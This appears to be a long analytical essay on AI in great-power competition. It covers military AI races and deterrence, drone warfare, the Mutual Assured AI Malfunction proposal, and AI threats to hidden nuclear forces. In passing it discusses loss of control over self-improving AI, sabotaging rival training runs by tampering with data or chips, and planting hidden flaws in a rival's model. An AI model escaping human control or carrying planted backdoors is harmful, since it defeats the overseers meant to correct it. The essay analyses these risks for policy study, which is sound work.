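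A modest lead is therefore fairly safe to pursue but adds little to deterrence. A decisive lead might deter very well once a state has it, but rivals would have the strongest reason to attack while the state is still acquiring it.

Nuclear weapons reduce this danger. If war did damage worth 4 or more, fighting now would be worth no more than 1, and the rising state could keep the peace by conceding this year's stake. So a race for AI superiority between nuclear powers is safer if the atomic age is not ending. The danger returns if the leader's AI could also disable the other side's nuclear forces. The Foundation for American Innovation's *An AI Capabilities Gap Can Endanger Nuclear Deterrence* (2026) raises a concern of this kind.

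### Showing a capability without losing it

A lead deters only if the rival knows about it. But revealing a capability can make it less useful, and cyber weapons are the clearest case. Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, exploited several Windows flaws that Microsoft did not know about. After security researchers discovered the worm in 2010, Microsoft repaired them. The attack proved what its makers could do, but they could no longer rely on the same flaws.

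How much a display helps a rival depends on what gives the weapon its advantage. A rival gains little from seeing a drone factory if the drones are dangerous because a state can build a hundred thousand of them, but if they are dangerous because their guidance software defeats jamming, each flight gives the rival a chance to study them, and a crashed one may reveal more. Peter Quaranto, writing for the University of Notre Dame's Kroc Institute, mentions four-legged "robot wolves" that can fire weapons, which China displayed at an exercise. Observers could see that the machines existed, but could learn much less about how well their software would work against an enemy trying to confuse it.

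A government can also describe what it could do without explaining how, but its rival may dismiss this as a boast, the problem Japan faced in 1904. Using a weapon in a real war is more convincing, but it also lets everyone else learn from it. Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026), in *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition because they both demonstrate new capabilities and spread them.

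### How long a lead lasts

Hartung compares the hope of exclusive control with the belief after 1945 that America could keep its nuclear advantage permanently. The American monopoly lasted four years, and nine countries now have nuclear weapons. He also lists earlier technologies that supporters expected to win wars, such as the "electronic battlefield" in Vietnam, Reagan's missile shield and the networked, precision-guided warfare associated with the 1991 Gulf War. In his view, they failed to work as promised, met cheap countermeasures or mattered less than morale and local knowledge. The last example is weaker than the others because the American-led coalition quickly defeated Iraq's army in 1991.

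Some leads do last. American submarines were much quieter than Soviet ones for decades because Moscow could not easily copy the design and manufacturing skill behind them. The gap narrowed in the 1980s, partly because an American spy ring had told Moscow how easily the US Navy could hear Soviet submarines.

Software is easier to steal than physical weapons such as submarines. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025), in *Against racing to AGI*, report that AI companies are generally thought to be at level two or three on a five-level security scale, where only level five would stop a top-priority operation by a well-resourced state. A competitor can also train its own system on a leading system's answers. Catching up may be easier than staying ahead if each improvement takes more computing power than the last.

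Rapid self-improvement could reverse this. If AI systems greatly accelerated AI research, a lead of a few months might grow too large for anyone to close. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that the same acceleration would make losing control of the systems more likely, and that no state would hold the lead if that happened.

Simpler weapons spread even without theft. Kempkey and colleagues cite a count of drone attacks by Mexican cartels that rose from 5 in 2020 to 233 in 2022, with another 260 in the first half of 2023. They add that such groups have so far gained human skills from war zones, not knowledge of AI. Military strength may also depend more on how many drones a state can build than on the quality of its best AI model, so a lead in software might not give it a military advantage.

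### The case against racing for dominance

The sharpest debate concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI at least as capable as the best humans at every cognitive task. In *The Manhattan Trap* (2024), Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argued that the case for racing to build superhuman AI is self-defeating. If such a system would give its owner a decisive military advantage, rivals have good reason to attack before anyone completes it. A race would also increase the risk of losing control of the system and would threaten liberal democracy by concentrating power in whoever controlled it. They concluded that the great powers face a problem of trust, like the hunters in Rousseau's stag hunt, and that each would do best if all held back.

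Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum develop a similar argument. They start from the usual picture of the race as a prisoner's dilemma, in which a state gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if nobody races, 2 if both race and 0 if only its rival does. They lower the value of a joint race to 1 because haste leaves less time for safety research and diplomacy. They lower the value of racing alone to 3 because being first might not bring domination. This gives the following payoffs to one state:

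| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| **State holds back** | 3 | 0 |
| **State races** | 3 | 1 |

They conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy. Racing is not strictly dominant in this table, but it is still weakly dominant, because it is never worse than holding back and is better if the rival races. Their case therefore depends on a further claim, that a state's restraint makes its rival less likely to race. If the rival is certain to race when the state does, racing is worth 1, and holding back is worth more than 1 if it reduces the chance that the rival races to below two-thirds. They say that only the order of the payoffs matters, so the exact threshold means little, but the two sides disagree about whether restraint would reduce that chance enough to make holding back the better choice.

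Karp replies that adversaries will proceed whatever America does. If he is right, American restraint would not stop them, and the table favours racing. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum take no position on what a state should do if it were certain of this, but they think such certainty is unrealistic. They cite a 2025 study by Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, who found that neither China's rhetoric nor the public evidence of its investments supported the view that it was racing to build AGI. If China is not racing, an American race might prompt it to start. A separate proposal would use the threat of sabotage to stop any state from winning such a race.

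Karp's premise is more convincing for ordinary military AI. Quaranto reports that the United States, China and others are racing to develop AI-powered weapons, and that Pete Hegseth, the US Secretary of War, announced a strategy in January to accelerate American "military AI dominance". Quaranto doubts that the race will make anyone safer. He suggests starting with voluntary safeguards, because the powers most invested in autonomous weapons oppose talks on a treaty. But even if rivals are certain to build AI weapons, that shows only that the United States should not fall far behind. Karp and Zamiska need a further argument for seeking exclusive control.

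### AI-assisted weapons in Ukraine, Taiwan and Iran

Both armies in Ukraine have reportedly used AI to guide swarms of drones over long distances and through air defences. The war provides considerable evidence about denial. Cheap drones can slow an advance and increase the attacker's losses, but Russia kept attacking after years of seeing this. Deterrence had already failed in February 2022, before either side had drones in such numbers, so the war cannot show whether a visible drone force would have prevented the invasion. It also does not test superiority, because each side quickly copied or countered the other's methods.

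Drones also help attackers. In June 2025, Ukrainian agents attacked air bases with more than a hundred small drones smuggled deep into Russia over several months. They destroyed between 20 and 40 warplanes, according to Air Force Times' *These wargames explored drone attacks on US military bases*. It is unclear how much AI contributed. A weapon that can destroy expensive aircraft on the ground in a surprise attack weakens crisis stability.

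American planning for the defence of Taiwan is the most direct attempt to use massed drones as a deterrent. In 2023 the Pentagon announced the Replicator programme to field thousands of cheap autonomous systems within two years and counter China's larger numbers of ships and missiles. The following year Admiral Samuel Paparo, the American commander in the region, said he wanted to turn the Taiwan Strait into an "unmanned hellscape" to delay an invasion while other forces arrived. Replicator reportedly delivered only hundreds of systems by its deadline.

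The plan fits the logic of denial well. If taking Taiwan were worth 10 to Beijing and an invasion brought losses worth 3 whatever the outcome, an attack would be worthwhile only if its chance of success exceeded 30%. Drones can lower that chance and increase the losses. They also threaten less of what China already has than a large force of long-range missiles would, which should ease the security dilemma. But Paparo said the plan relied on classified capabilities, so Beijing cannot verify part of the threat. China can also build drones in great numbers, and if its leaders thought the island would soon be much harder to take, they might prefer to act early. The absence of an invasion is weak evidence that the plan works, because China had not invaded before the plan existed either.

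DW reports that Maven supplied data for numerous airstrikes in the 2026 war with Iran. The software is meant to shorten the time between identifying a target and attacking it. Evidence from the war may eventually show how well it does this and how many of its targets were wrong. The war cannot show that AI deters, because deterrence uses a threat to make force unnecessary, and the bombing was a use of force. Other governments may have become more cautious after watching it, or they may have learned to hide and disperse their forces. The war does illustrate that one-sided superiority is limited as a route to peace, because it does nothing to stop the stronger state from attacking.

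### Does losing a drone escalate less than losing a crew?

A lead in uncrewed weapons could also affect peace by changing how states respond to a clash. In October 2015 Turkey shot down a Russian drone, and Russia publicly ignored it. A month later Turkey shot down a crewed Russian jet, and Russia bombed Turkish-backed rebels and supply convoys in Syria. Two incidents are not enough to show that the crew made the difference, so Lin-Greenberg (2022) tested this with an experiment in *Wargame of Drones*.

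He recruited 28 people with military experience and randomly assigned them to seven teams. Each team acted as an American planning cell and had thirty minutes to recommend a response to the same fictional crisis, in which a country called Katunia had shot down an unarmed US reconnaissance aircraft with a missile over the territory of an American ally. Four teams learned that the aircraft was a Predator drone. The other three learned that it was a crewed MC-12 and that all four people aboard had died.

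The four drone teams proposed diplomatic protests, threats of sanctions, fighter escorts for later flights or shows of force, but no military strikes. All three teams that had lost a crew proposed strikes, and two of them also wanted to send forces into Katunia to recover the bodies. If three of the seven teams would have chosen strikes regardless of which aircraft they had lost, the chance that random assignment would put all three in the group that lost a crew is 1 in 35, or about 3%.

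The discussions help explain the difference. Members of the drone teams joked about sending Katunia a bill, and one team agreed it was not going to war over a Predator. An army colonel on a team that had lost a crew said "the gloves are off". Anger was only part of the reason, and most of the talk was about preventing further attacks and protecting America's reputation. Several drone teams also worried about looking weak, but thought a strike would risk more than the aircraft was worth.

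The two versions of the game differed in the number of deaths as well as in the type of aircraft. Lin-Greenberg separated the two effects in a survey of 158 US military officers, who chose from five responses, from no action to a limited airstrike. On average they favoured a milder response to the loss of a drone than to the loss of a crewed aircraft, even when the pilot had survived. All the participants were American and the games had no live opponent, so the results may not hold for Chinese or Russian officers, or for the politicians who would make the final decision. A government might also lose patience after repeated attacks on its drones.

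The same restraint may invite more attacks. In another wargame, Lin-Greenberg found that players were more willing to shoot down a drone when they expected a mild response. Uncrewed aircraft could therefore lead to more clashes while making each one less likely to escalate, much as nuclear weapons may have done for limited wars. The games used a remotely piloted Predator, so they do not show how officers would respond to losing an autonomous aircraft, or to an attack that one started without orders.

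Drones may also be worse at showing resolve. In games described in Military Times' *Will the rise of drone warfare unintentionally drag the world into more* (2019), some players preferred to send a crewed bomber rather than an uncrewed equivalent, because risking a crew showed that the United States had "skin in the game". Many teams asked to send both. In a statement quoted in Drezner's *Another Bizarre Corporate Manifesto Released Into the Wild*, Palantir suggests that the country should fight its next war only if everyone shares the risk and the cost. Uncrewed weapons would make that condition harder to meet, because their main attraction is that they put fewer of the country's own people at risk.

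## Mutual sabotage of superintelligence projects

Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is a proposal to keep any state from winning the race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, introduced it in *Superintelligence Strategy* in March 2025. They argue that states will sabotage any rival project that seems close to giving its owner sole control of superintelligence, and that the threat alone should discourage such projects.

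### Why a bid for sole control threatens rivals

Hendrycks and colleagues argue that rivals have reason to fear a superintelligence project whether or not the state building it keeps control of the system. If it does, it could use the system to invent weapons that nobody else can match. Some might give the state an overwhelming conventional advantage, and others might even let it disarm a nuclear power. If the state loses control, the system might threaten everyone, including the state's allies.

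A small lead could grow quickly through what *Superintelligence Strategy* calls an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research without human help. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works a hundred times as fast as a person and is copied 10,000 times. Even if these copies sped up progress only tenfold, they would do a decade of research in a year. By the time a rival six months behind began its own recursion, the leader would have made five years of progress at the ordinary pace.

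Any promise by the leader not to abuse its position would face an extreme form of the commitment problem. In *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*, a December 2025 review of the debate, Delaney suggests that the United States could write into its AI's rules that the system must not help overthrow foreign governments and must block any successor that lacks this rule. Delaney suspects that Washington would be reluctant to accept such a tight constraint.

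States have considered preventive attacks for similar reasons. Hendrycks and colleagues point out that the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme in the early 1960s. But it did not attack, and China tested its first bomb in 1964, so the case is also an example of restraint.

### From espionage to air strikes

Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation, starting with espionage. Intelligence agencies might break into a company's messaging software or its employees' phones to learn what it is building. Covert sabotage comes next. An insider could tamper with the training data, or hackers could make chips fail more often, so that the finished system performs poorly and nobody is sure why. Training runs are hard to predict even when nothing is wrong, which helps hide such attacks. If sabotage fails, a state could use cyberattacks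 to disable a data centre's cooling or power supply, then bomb the site, and finally threaten targets that have nothing to do with AI. Hendrycks and colleagues think air strikes would probably be unnecessary.

They believe this is already the default situation between the AI powers. A government that bids for sole control must expect a rival to wreck the project before it is finished, so it has little reason to begin. They argue that this requires no treaty, as long as each state understands its position. A state could not easily escape sabotage by building underground. Construction would take three to five times as long as for an ordinary data centre and could bring the total cost to several hundred billion dollars, and rivals could sabotage the site before it was finished.

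*Superintelligence Strategy* still calls for governments to maintain this deterrence. It says each side should explain in advance how it would respond to dangerous projects, and build its large data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. Neither side should try to make its data centres invulnerable. The model is the 1972 treaty in which the United States and the Soviet Union limited missile defences so that each remained open to retaliation.

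### How MAIM differs from nuclear deterrence

The name invites a comparison with mutual assured destruction, but the two work differently.

| | Nuclear deterrence | MAIM |
|---|---|---|
| **What it should prevent** | A nuclear attack | A development programme |
| **Warning** | A launch that satellites and radars can detect | Gradual progress, much of it in software |
| **Threat** | Retaliation after the attack | Sabotage before the project succeeds |
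| **Cost to the target** | Destroyed cities | A lost or delayed project, unless the conflict spreads |
| **Source of stability** | Weapons that survive a first strike | Data centres that stay open to attack |
| **If a state carries out the threat** | Deterrence has failed | Deterrence may continue |

Wildeford and Delaney emphasized these differences in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work* in April 2025. They list seven features that made nuclear deterrence effective, including an unmistakable red line, clear attribution of an attack, near-certain retaliation and warheads that do not launch themselves. They find that MAIM lacks or might lack each one.

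Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) replied in September, in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, that such tests rest on a misunderstanding of the proposal. MAIM relies on pre-emption, which they compare to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, so it does not need weapons that can survive a first strike. It does not need attribution either, because a state will hesitate to start a project that someone is likely to sabotage, whoever it is.

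This answers part of the objection, but if MAIM does not work like nuclear deterrence, the peace since 1945 is not evidence that it would succeed. Attacks on nuclear programmes are a closer comparison, and their record is mixed. Israel destroyed Iraq's Osirak reactor in 1981, after which Iraq began a larger, secret programme. Unlike Iraq and Iran, the United States and China could retaliate with nuclear weapons. Attribution may not be necessary for deterring the project, but it matters more than Hendrycks and Khoja allow, because a government that blames the wrong country for sabotage may retaliate against that country.

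### Can rivals see progress and agree on a red line?

MAIM can work only if rivals can see each other's progress, agree on a red line, do lasting damage to a project that crosses it, and keep any retaliation limited.

Large data centres are easy to see from space, and governments can follow shipments of chips. Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), published in AI Frontiers, a magazine that Hendrycks edits, argues that this is not enough, because new algorithms, model designs and ways of learning from data may matter just as much, and satellites cannot photograph them. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a strong model built with far less computing power than its American competitors used. Senior officials from the Biden and Trump administrations said it had surprised them.

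Arnold describes two ways to misjudge a rival. American analysts might see China stockpiling chips for an ordinary cloud-computing network and conclude that China was close to superintelligence, which could lead to an unnecessary attack. Or they might miss a new kind of model and do nothing until it was too late. If both sides think missing a real threat is the worse mistake, they will lean towards attacking on weak evidence, and crisis stability will disappear.

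Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that AI inspectors could protect a site's secrets by reporting only whether it complied. They expect the threat of sabotage to persuade rivals to accept inspection. David Abecassis finds this circular in *Refining MAIM* (2025), published by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which favours halting work on superintelligence. A state must be able to see what a rival is doing before it can credibly threaten to punish it, so it cannot use that threat to gain inspections. It could threaten other targets instead, but that would look like blackmail.

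Arnold warns in an article that poor information could lead to a premature attack, as do Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr of RAND in a critique. Hendrycks and Khoja accept the danger but attribute it to the race, which would be opaque with or without MAIM. That is a fair defence of MAIM as an alternative to an unrestrained race, but it does not support their original description of the situation as stable.

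The red line they prefer is the intelligence recursion, in which thousands of AI systems design the next generation by themselves. But automation increases gradually, and a company that automates a little more of its research each month may never take a step that seems to justify a war. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026), in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race*, think the early stages of a recursion may already be visible in coding agents' work for AI engineers. Abecassis adds that permitted use is very close to forbidden use, since a model good enough to write software on its own is probably useful for AI research too. If a recursion took only days or weeks, a rival might have no time to respond.

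Hendrycks and Khoja answer that in most projections a recursion would take months or years, and that a vague red line can still deter. For example, American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, without saying how destructive, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. This example gives their argument limited support, because a blackout is sudden and obvious to both sides, while a recursion might resemble ordinary business until late in the process. Rivals may also have left the grid alone for other reasons.

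Abecassis would draw the line much earlier, at the manufacture of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Both are easier to monitor and leave more time to act. But a line there would also restrict a great deal of harmless AI, and states would have to give up some of the benefits.

### Would sabotage do lasting damage?

Developers save copies of a model as they train it and watch its performance closely. Abecassis therefore expects them to discover most tampering, go back to an earlier copy and lose only some time. Hardware is also difficult to damage. Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the Iranian centrifuges it could have reached. Abecassis has taken part in tabletop exercises in which teams playing the United States and China sabotaged each other's AI projects. The attacks slowed both sides but did not stop development in any of the exercises.

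Hendrycks and Khoja stress how vulnerable the industry is. The largest data centres give off too much heat to hide easily, security at most laboratories is lax, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years. Defending against these threats would take money and time away from research. Delaney adds that an attacker might not need to destroy anything. If China planted hidden flaws in an American model, or merely claimed to have done so, the United States might not dare to use it in war.

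This exposure may not last. In a comment on Delaney's review, one reader calculated that if training becomes three times cheaper each year, a model that costs a billion dollars today will cost about $4 million in five years. A state could then train it at a small secret site, and watching the big data centres would reveal little.

The damage needed to deter a state from racing depends on how much it values winning. Suppose a state values sole control of superintelligence at 100 and the project costs 10. If the state risks losing only the project, racing is worthwhile whenever the chance of escaping sabotage is above 10%, so attacks must succeed more than 90% of the time to deter it. If the rival will also inflict losses of 40 whether or not the project survives, attacks need to succeed only more than half the time. But attacking wider targets changes the strategy from deterrence by denial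 to deterrence by punishment, which Abecassis considers much more likely to escalate.

Hendrycks and Khoja quote a related argument from Rehman and his RAND co-authors. A state that gives up its programme to avoid sabotage loses the programme anyway, so if sabotage would leave it little worse off, it may as well continue. Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even against a state determined to race. The state learns from mild attacks which methods alarm its rivals, and it has to spend money on protection that it would rather spend on research. They also expect that no state would keep racing against such a strong response, but the argument about incentives makes that far from certain.

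### Would retaliation stay limited?

A state that damages a rival's data centre attacks property the rival may consider vital to its economy and armed forces. Wildeford and Delaney note that the 2018 US Nuclear Posture Review allowed for a nuclear response to a severe cyberattack. China might therefore decide that sabotage is more dangerous than letting the United States get ahead. An air strike would be even riskier. Delaney points out that China's long-range missiles can carry nuclear warheads and that the United States could not tell whether a missile in flight was nuclear or conventional.

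Analysts also disagree about who would be seen as the aggressor. Rehman and his co-authors call the threat of sabotage coercive. Hendrycks and Khoja regard it as self-defence, because they think the state seeking total dominance is the one coercing others, and they expect norms to change as governments grasp the stakes. Wildeford and Delaney observe that most people currently see training an AI model as normal business and bombing a data centre as an act of war. A government that believed its own work was legitimate would be more likely to retaliate against sabotage.

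*Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Zachary Burdette and Hiwot Demelash, may be the most careful estimate of the danger of war. They considered what would push a state towards preventive attack and applied this to three scenarios involving artificial general intelligence. They concluded that the probability of war is low in absolute terms, and that a state is more likely to attack to preserve its own monopoly than to stop a rival from gaining one. If they are right, MAIM addresses the less likely kind of attack, because a leader that has already succeeded would have more reason to sabotage the states behind it than they would have had to stop it from succeeding.

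Rendall and colleagues give several reasons to think preventive war is unlikely. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, an attack might not work, and it is hard to imagine a state going to war with a nuclear power over an apparently harmless activity. But the United States accepted some risk of nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and a government that could see an intelligence recursion under way might accept such a risk too.

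In the newsletter *Import AI 430*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) draws a dilemma from the RAND paper. Telling governments that AI could transform the balance of power may make them more willing to attack, but not telling them would leave them unprepared for the technology. MAIM depends on telling them, because states cannot deter a rival's bid for dominance if they have not noticed the danger.

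### How likely are all the conditions to hold?

Delaney tries to put numbers on the argument. He gives a 70% chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone had superintelligence. If so, he thinks it 60% likely that Chinese attacks would delay American AI by at least six months. If they did, he thinks it 60% likely that the United States would back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three hold.

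The three probabilities can be multiplied whether or not the premises are largely independent, as Delaney calls them, because each later probability already assumes that the earlier premises hold. The product is correct if the probabilities are, but they are one researcher's judgement. The reader who calculated the falling cost of training arrived at 90%, 95% and 70%, or about 60% overall, mainly by counting low-level cyberattacks as sabotage even if they caused no great delay.

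The chance that all four conditions discussed above hold depends on whether they are independent. If they are, and each has a 70% chance of holding, all four would hold with probability 0.7^4, or about 24%. A plan whose parts each look fairly sound can still be more likely to fail than to work.

But the conditions probably affect each other. Suppose relations between Washington and Beijing are equally likely to be good or bad, and that each condition has a 90% chance of holding if they are good and a 50% chance if they are bad. Each still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance that all four hold rises to about 36%, because inspections, agreed limits and restraint tend to come together. Other links make MAIM less likely to work. The more damage an attack does, the harder it is to keep retaliation limited, and successful spying encourages the victim to hide its work. If we know only that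 each condition has a 70% chance, the chance that all four hold could be anywhere from zero to 70%.

Mutual sabotage could fail without leading to war. If sabotage is too weak, the likely result is a slow, contested race like the one in the tabletop exercises. War is more likely if attacks do serious damage that the target cannot tolerate.

### An end state or a route to agreement?

Hendrycks and colleagues do not expect the standoff to last for decades. Hendrycks and Khoja describe MAIM as a way to gain some years for states to build a verification system. They argue that rivals that can already hurt each other's projects have a reason to accept inspections, and that an arms control agreement is easier to trust when each side can disable a project that breaks it.

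Sabotage could also lead states away from an agreement. Wildeford and Delaney describe an alternative in which the United States promises massive retaliation for any sabotage, protects its data centres and hides its progress. They call this risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines. Such a policy would be easy to defend domestically if sabotage had already begun. Its secrecy would make a later agreement harder to verify.

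Deterrence and keeping models from terrorists also require different levels of security. Delaney suggests that a country that wants MAIM to work should not protect its AI laboratories to the highest standard, so that rivals can keep watching and do not feel forced to use missiles. But Hendrycks and colleagues also want to keep powerful models away from terrorists. Security would therefore have to be weak enough for Chinese intelligence to get through but strong enough to stop anyone less capable. A state that can sabotage a model can often steal it too.

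Some RAND researchers would rather reduce the fear that makes sabotage attractive. Mazarr's *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* proposes mutual restraint, assurance and resilience in place of threats of preventive war. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also relies on resilience, drawing on the developments that stabilized the nuclear rivalry. A state that can survive a rival's lead has less reason to attack before the rival gains it. This approach would be less dangerous than MAIM if it worked, but it offers little protection if the leading state loses control of its own system.

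On 25 September 2026, after a summit between Trump and Xi, the United States announced a channel for AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" with China, which Beijing called the China-US AI Dialogue. The next exchange was due by November. An incident channel could be useful on the lower steps of the escalation ladder, where sabotage or an ordinary bug might explain a failed training run. Agreeing on a red line would be harder, because each government would have to say which AI research it would not tolerate from a rival and accept the same limit on its own companies.

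## AI and the survival of hidden nuclear forces

A government that wants to sabotage a rival's AI project, or to dominate its rivals by building the best AI, has to consider their nuclear weapons. These weapons restrain it only if a rival could still use them after an attack. Nikita Lalwani, in an interview with Luisa Rodriguez of the 80,000 Hours podcast, calls this second-strike capability the central pillar of nuclear deterrence. It depends largely on keeping weapons hidden from an enemy, and AI may become very good at finding them.

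### Why retaliation depends on hiding

An attacker knows where a rival's missile silos and bomber bases are and can plan years in advance to hit them. Submarines and mobile launchers are harder targets because they move. A mobile launcher carries a missile by road or rail and can leave its base to hide in forests or tunnels, while a missile submarine can patrol underwater for months. A nearby nuclear explosion would destroy either one, so their survival depends on the attacker not knowing where they are.

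Lalwani points out that a "splendid first strike", which would destroy a rival's whole arsenal, requires the attacker to pinpoint every submarine and mobile launcher. One submarine can carry dozens of warheads, so a state that destroyed nine out of ten of its rival's submarines could still lose many of its own cities.

Secrecy is fragile protection because a country may not notice when it has lost it. Engineers can test how much blast a silo will withstand, but a navy cannot easily find out whether a rival has learned to follow its submarines, and Moscow needed spies to do so.

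### How AI could help the searcher

A single sensor reveals little. A satellite may see a mobile launcher for only a few minutes, and an underwater microphone records waves, whales and merchant ships along with any submarine. AI could combine data from many sensors faster than human analysts can. *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* (Horowitz, 2026) describes how algorithms might merge data from drones and other sources to follow mobile launchers almost in real time. Sensors in narrow passages, such as the waters between Greenland, Iceland and Britain, could detect submarines leaving on patrol.

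Several navies are interested in using AI to track submarines. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, an American research effort that aimed to build large oceanographic datasets and train algorithms to track submarines better than people do. According to an essay from the Modern War Institute at West Point, the US military academy, Chinese analysts have considered using large groups of underwater drones to follow American missile submarines through such passages. The essay adds that AI might detect traces now too faint to use, such as tiny temperature changes or disturbances in a submarine's wake.

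AI could also speed up the invention of new sensors. Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), in the OpenAI paper *AI and International Security*, imagine that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing advance ten times as fast. The following decade would then bring a century of ordinary progress. The United States plans to build twelve Columbia-class missile submarines. Before the last one's first patrol, submarine detection would be fifty years beyond the level expected at the end of that submarine's service life. The tenfold figure is an assumption chosen to illustrate a problem for planners, and faster research could also make submarines quieter. But a navy that buys a submarine to last for decades is relying on it to stay hard to find for that long.

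### Why a shared breakthrough matters more than better searching

The danger this creates depends on whether submarines are found independently or all together. Suppose a state has four at sea and a rival has a 50% chance of finding and destroying each one. If these outcomes are independent, the chance that at least one submarine survives is 1 − 0.5^4, or about 94%. If a single breakthrough exposes either all of them or none, that chance falls to 50%, even though the risk to each submarine is unchanged.

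| Chance of losing each submarine | At least one survives if losses are independent | At least one survives if one breakthrough exposes all |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 94% | 50% |
| 90% | 34% | 10% |

A disarming strike is very difficult if the loss of one submarine doesn't make the loss of the others more likely. To be 99% confident of destroying all four submarines, an attacker would need a 99.75% chance of destroying each. A state can also protect itself by sending more submarines to sea. If each has a 90% chance of being lost, increasing the number from four to eight raises the chance that at least one survives from 34% to 57%. The extra submarines don't help if a single breakthrough exposes them all.

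Real risks probably fall between these extremes. Suppose there is a 20% chance of a breakthrough that lets an attacker find and destroy every submarine, and that otherwise each faces an independent 37.5% chance of destruction. Each submarine's overall risk is still 50%, but the chance that at least one survives falls from 94% to 78%. Nearly all the risk of losing every submarine comes from the breakthrough.

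AI makes it more plausible that a whole class of submarine could become detectable at once, because one algorithm that recognises the class could be copied to every sensor that listens for it. The best protection is to have different types of hidden forces. A method for finding submarines is unlikely to reveal missile trucks in a forest, so a state with both is safer than one with twice as many of either. Britain lacks this protection because all its nuclear weapons are on submarines.

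### Missile defence and attacks on command

An attacker does not need to destroy every weapon if it can shoot down the surviving missiles or block the order to fire them.

Missile defence would give little protection against a full arsenal. If a state launched 1,000 warheads and the defence stopped 90% of them, 100 would still reach their targets. But if a first strike had left the state only ten, one would get through on average, and there would be about a 35% chance that none did (0.9^10). The 35% figure assumes that each interception is independent, but a decoy that fools one interceptor may fool them all. Because a shield is more effective against an arsenal depleted by a first strike, a state may fear it even when its rival sincerely calls it defensive. The Modern War Institute essay suggests that Golden Dome, the planned American shield, could lead adversaries to automate their retaliation.

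Cyberattacks on command systems could disable many weapons through one fault. Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *Nuclear Deterrence in the Age of AGI*, an article for the legal and security site Lawfare, note that American nuclear weapons are not networked and so cannot be hacked directly. The systems that transmit launch orders may be more exposed, but states have prepared for losing communications. British missile submarines, for example, carry a sealed letter in which the prime minister tells the captain what to do if Britain's government has been destroyed, so a submarine might still launch its missiles after its communications were cut off.

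Secret access to a rival's command system might also lead both sides to expect to win a confrontation. Rendall and colleagues point out that a state could enter one without knowing that an enemy had already compromised its systems. The intruder cannot correct its rival's mistake without revealing the access and so losing it.

### How AI could change the decision to strike first

Suppose a government fears that its rival is about to attack, and puts the probability at s. If it waits and the attack comes, it loses W. If it strikes first, it loses F, because some of the rival's weapons will survive and hit back. Waiting costs nothing if no attack comes. Striking first then looks better when

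s × W > F

With W at 100 and F at 40, the government strikes only if it thinks an attack is more than 40% likely. If AI helps it find more of the rival's weapons and so reduces F to 10, the threshold falls to 10%.

A lower threshold for striking makes false alarms much more dangerous. Suppose that during a crisis the chance of an attack on a given night is 1%, and that a warning system detects 99% of real attacks but also gives a false alarm on 5% of quiet nights. If the alarm sounds, the chance that an attack is coming is about 17% (0.0099 ÷ 0.0594). A government with a 40% threshold would wait, but one with a 10% threshold would strike, and five times out of six it would start a nuclear war when no attack was coming.

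The state with the weaker AI also has reason to hurry. If waiting now meant losing its whole arsenal and being at its rival's mercy, W might rise from 100 to 160, which would lower its threshold from 40% to 25%. Each side would also know that the other had become quicker to strike, so it would think an attack more likely.

This calculation shows how the incentive changes, but it cannot predict what a frightened leader will do. It leaves out much of what governments can do in a crisis, such as sending more submarines to sea, dispersing their launchers or telephoning each other. Leaders could also doubt an untested tracking system. If they thought it only 50% likely to work, F would average 25, halfway between 10 and 40, and the threshold would also be 25. Fearon doubts that fear of a first strike has ever caused a war by itself, and that doubt applies here too.

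A tracking system can be dangerous even if it doesn't work. RAND researchers Edward Geist and Andrew Lohn warned in a 2018 report that even a modest improvement in combining data on enemy missiles might badly damage a state's sense of security (quoted in Defense One, *Experts Say AI Could Raise the Risks of Nuclear War*, 2018). Geist said in an article published by the World Economic Forum (2018) that people who think they will lose if they hesitate may have "itchier trigger fingers".

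Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, adds that governments may have little time to adjust. In Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), he argues that the Cold War became fairly stable only after years of work on strategy, diplomacy and contacts between the two militaries, whereas AI could change the situation within weeks or months. He writes that a state that believed a rival was about to neutralise its deterrent could face overwhelming pressure to strike first, even if its information were incomplete.

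### Physical limits and deception

There are good reasons to doubt that AI will make hidden forces easy to destroy. Horowitz points out that an attacker has to do more than see a mobile launcher. It must track every launcher across a large country at once, send their positions to its weapons and hit the launchers before they move. If a launcher can travel at 40 kilometres an hour and a missile takes thirty minutes to arrive, the launcher could be anywhere within 20 kilometres of where the attacker last saw it, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. Better software does not shorten the missile's flight, although it might help guide it on the way.

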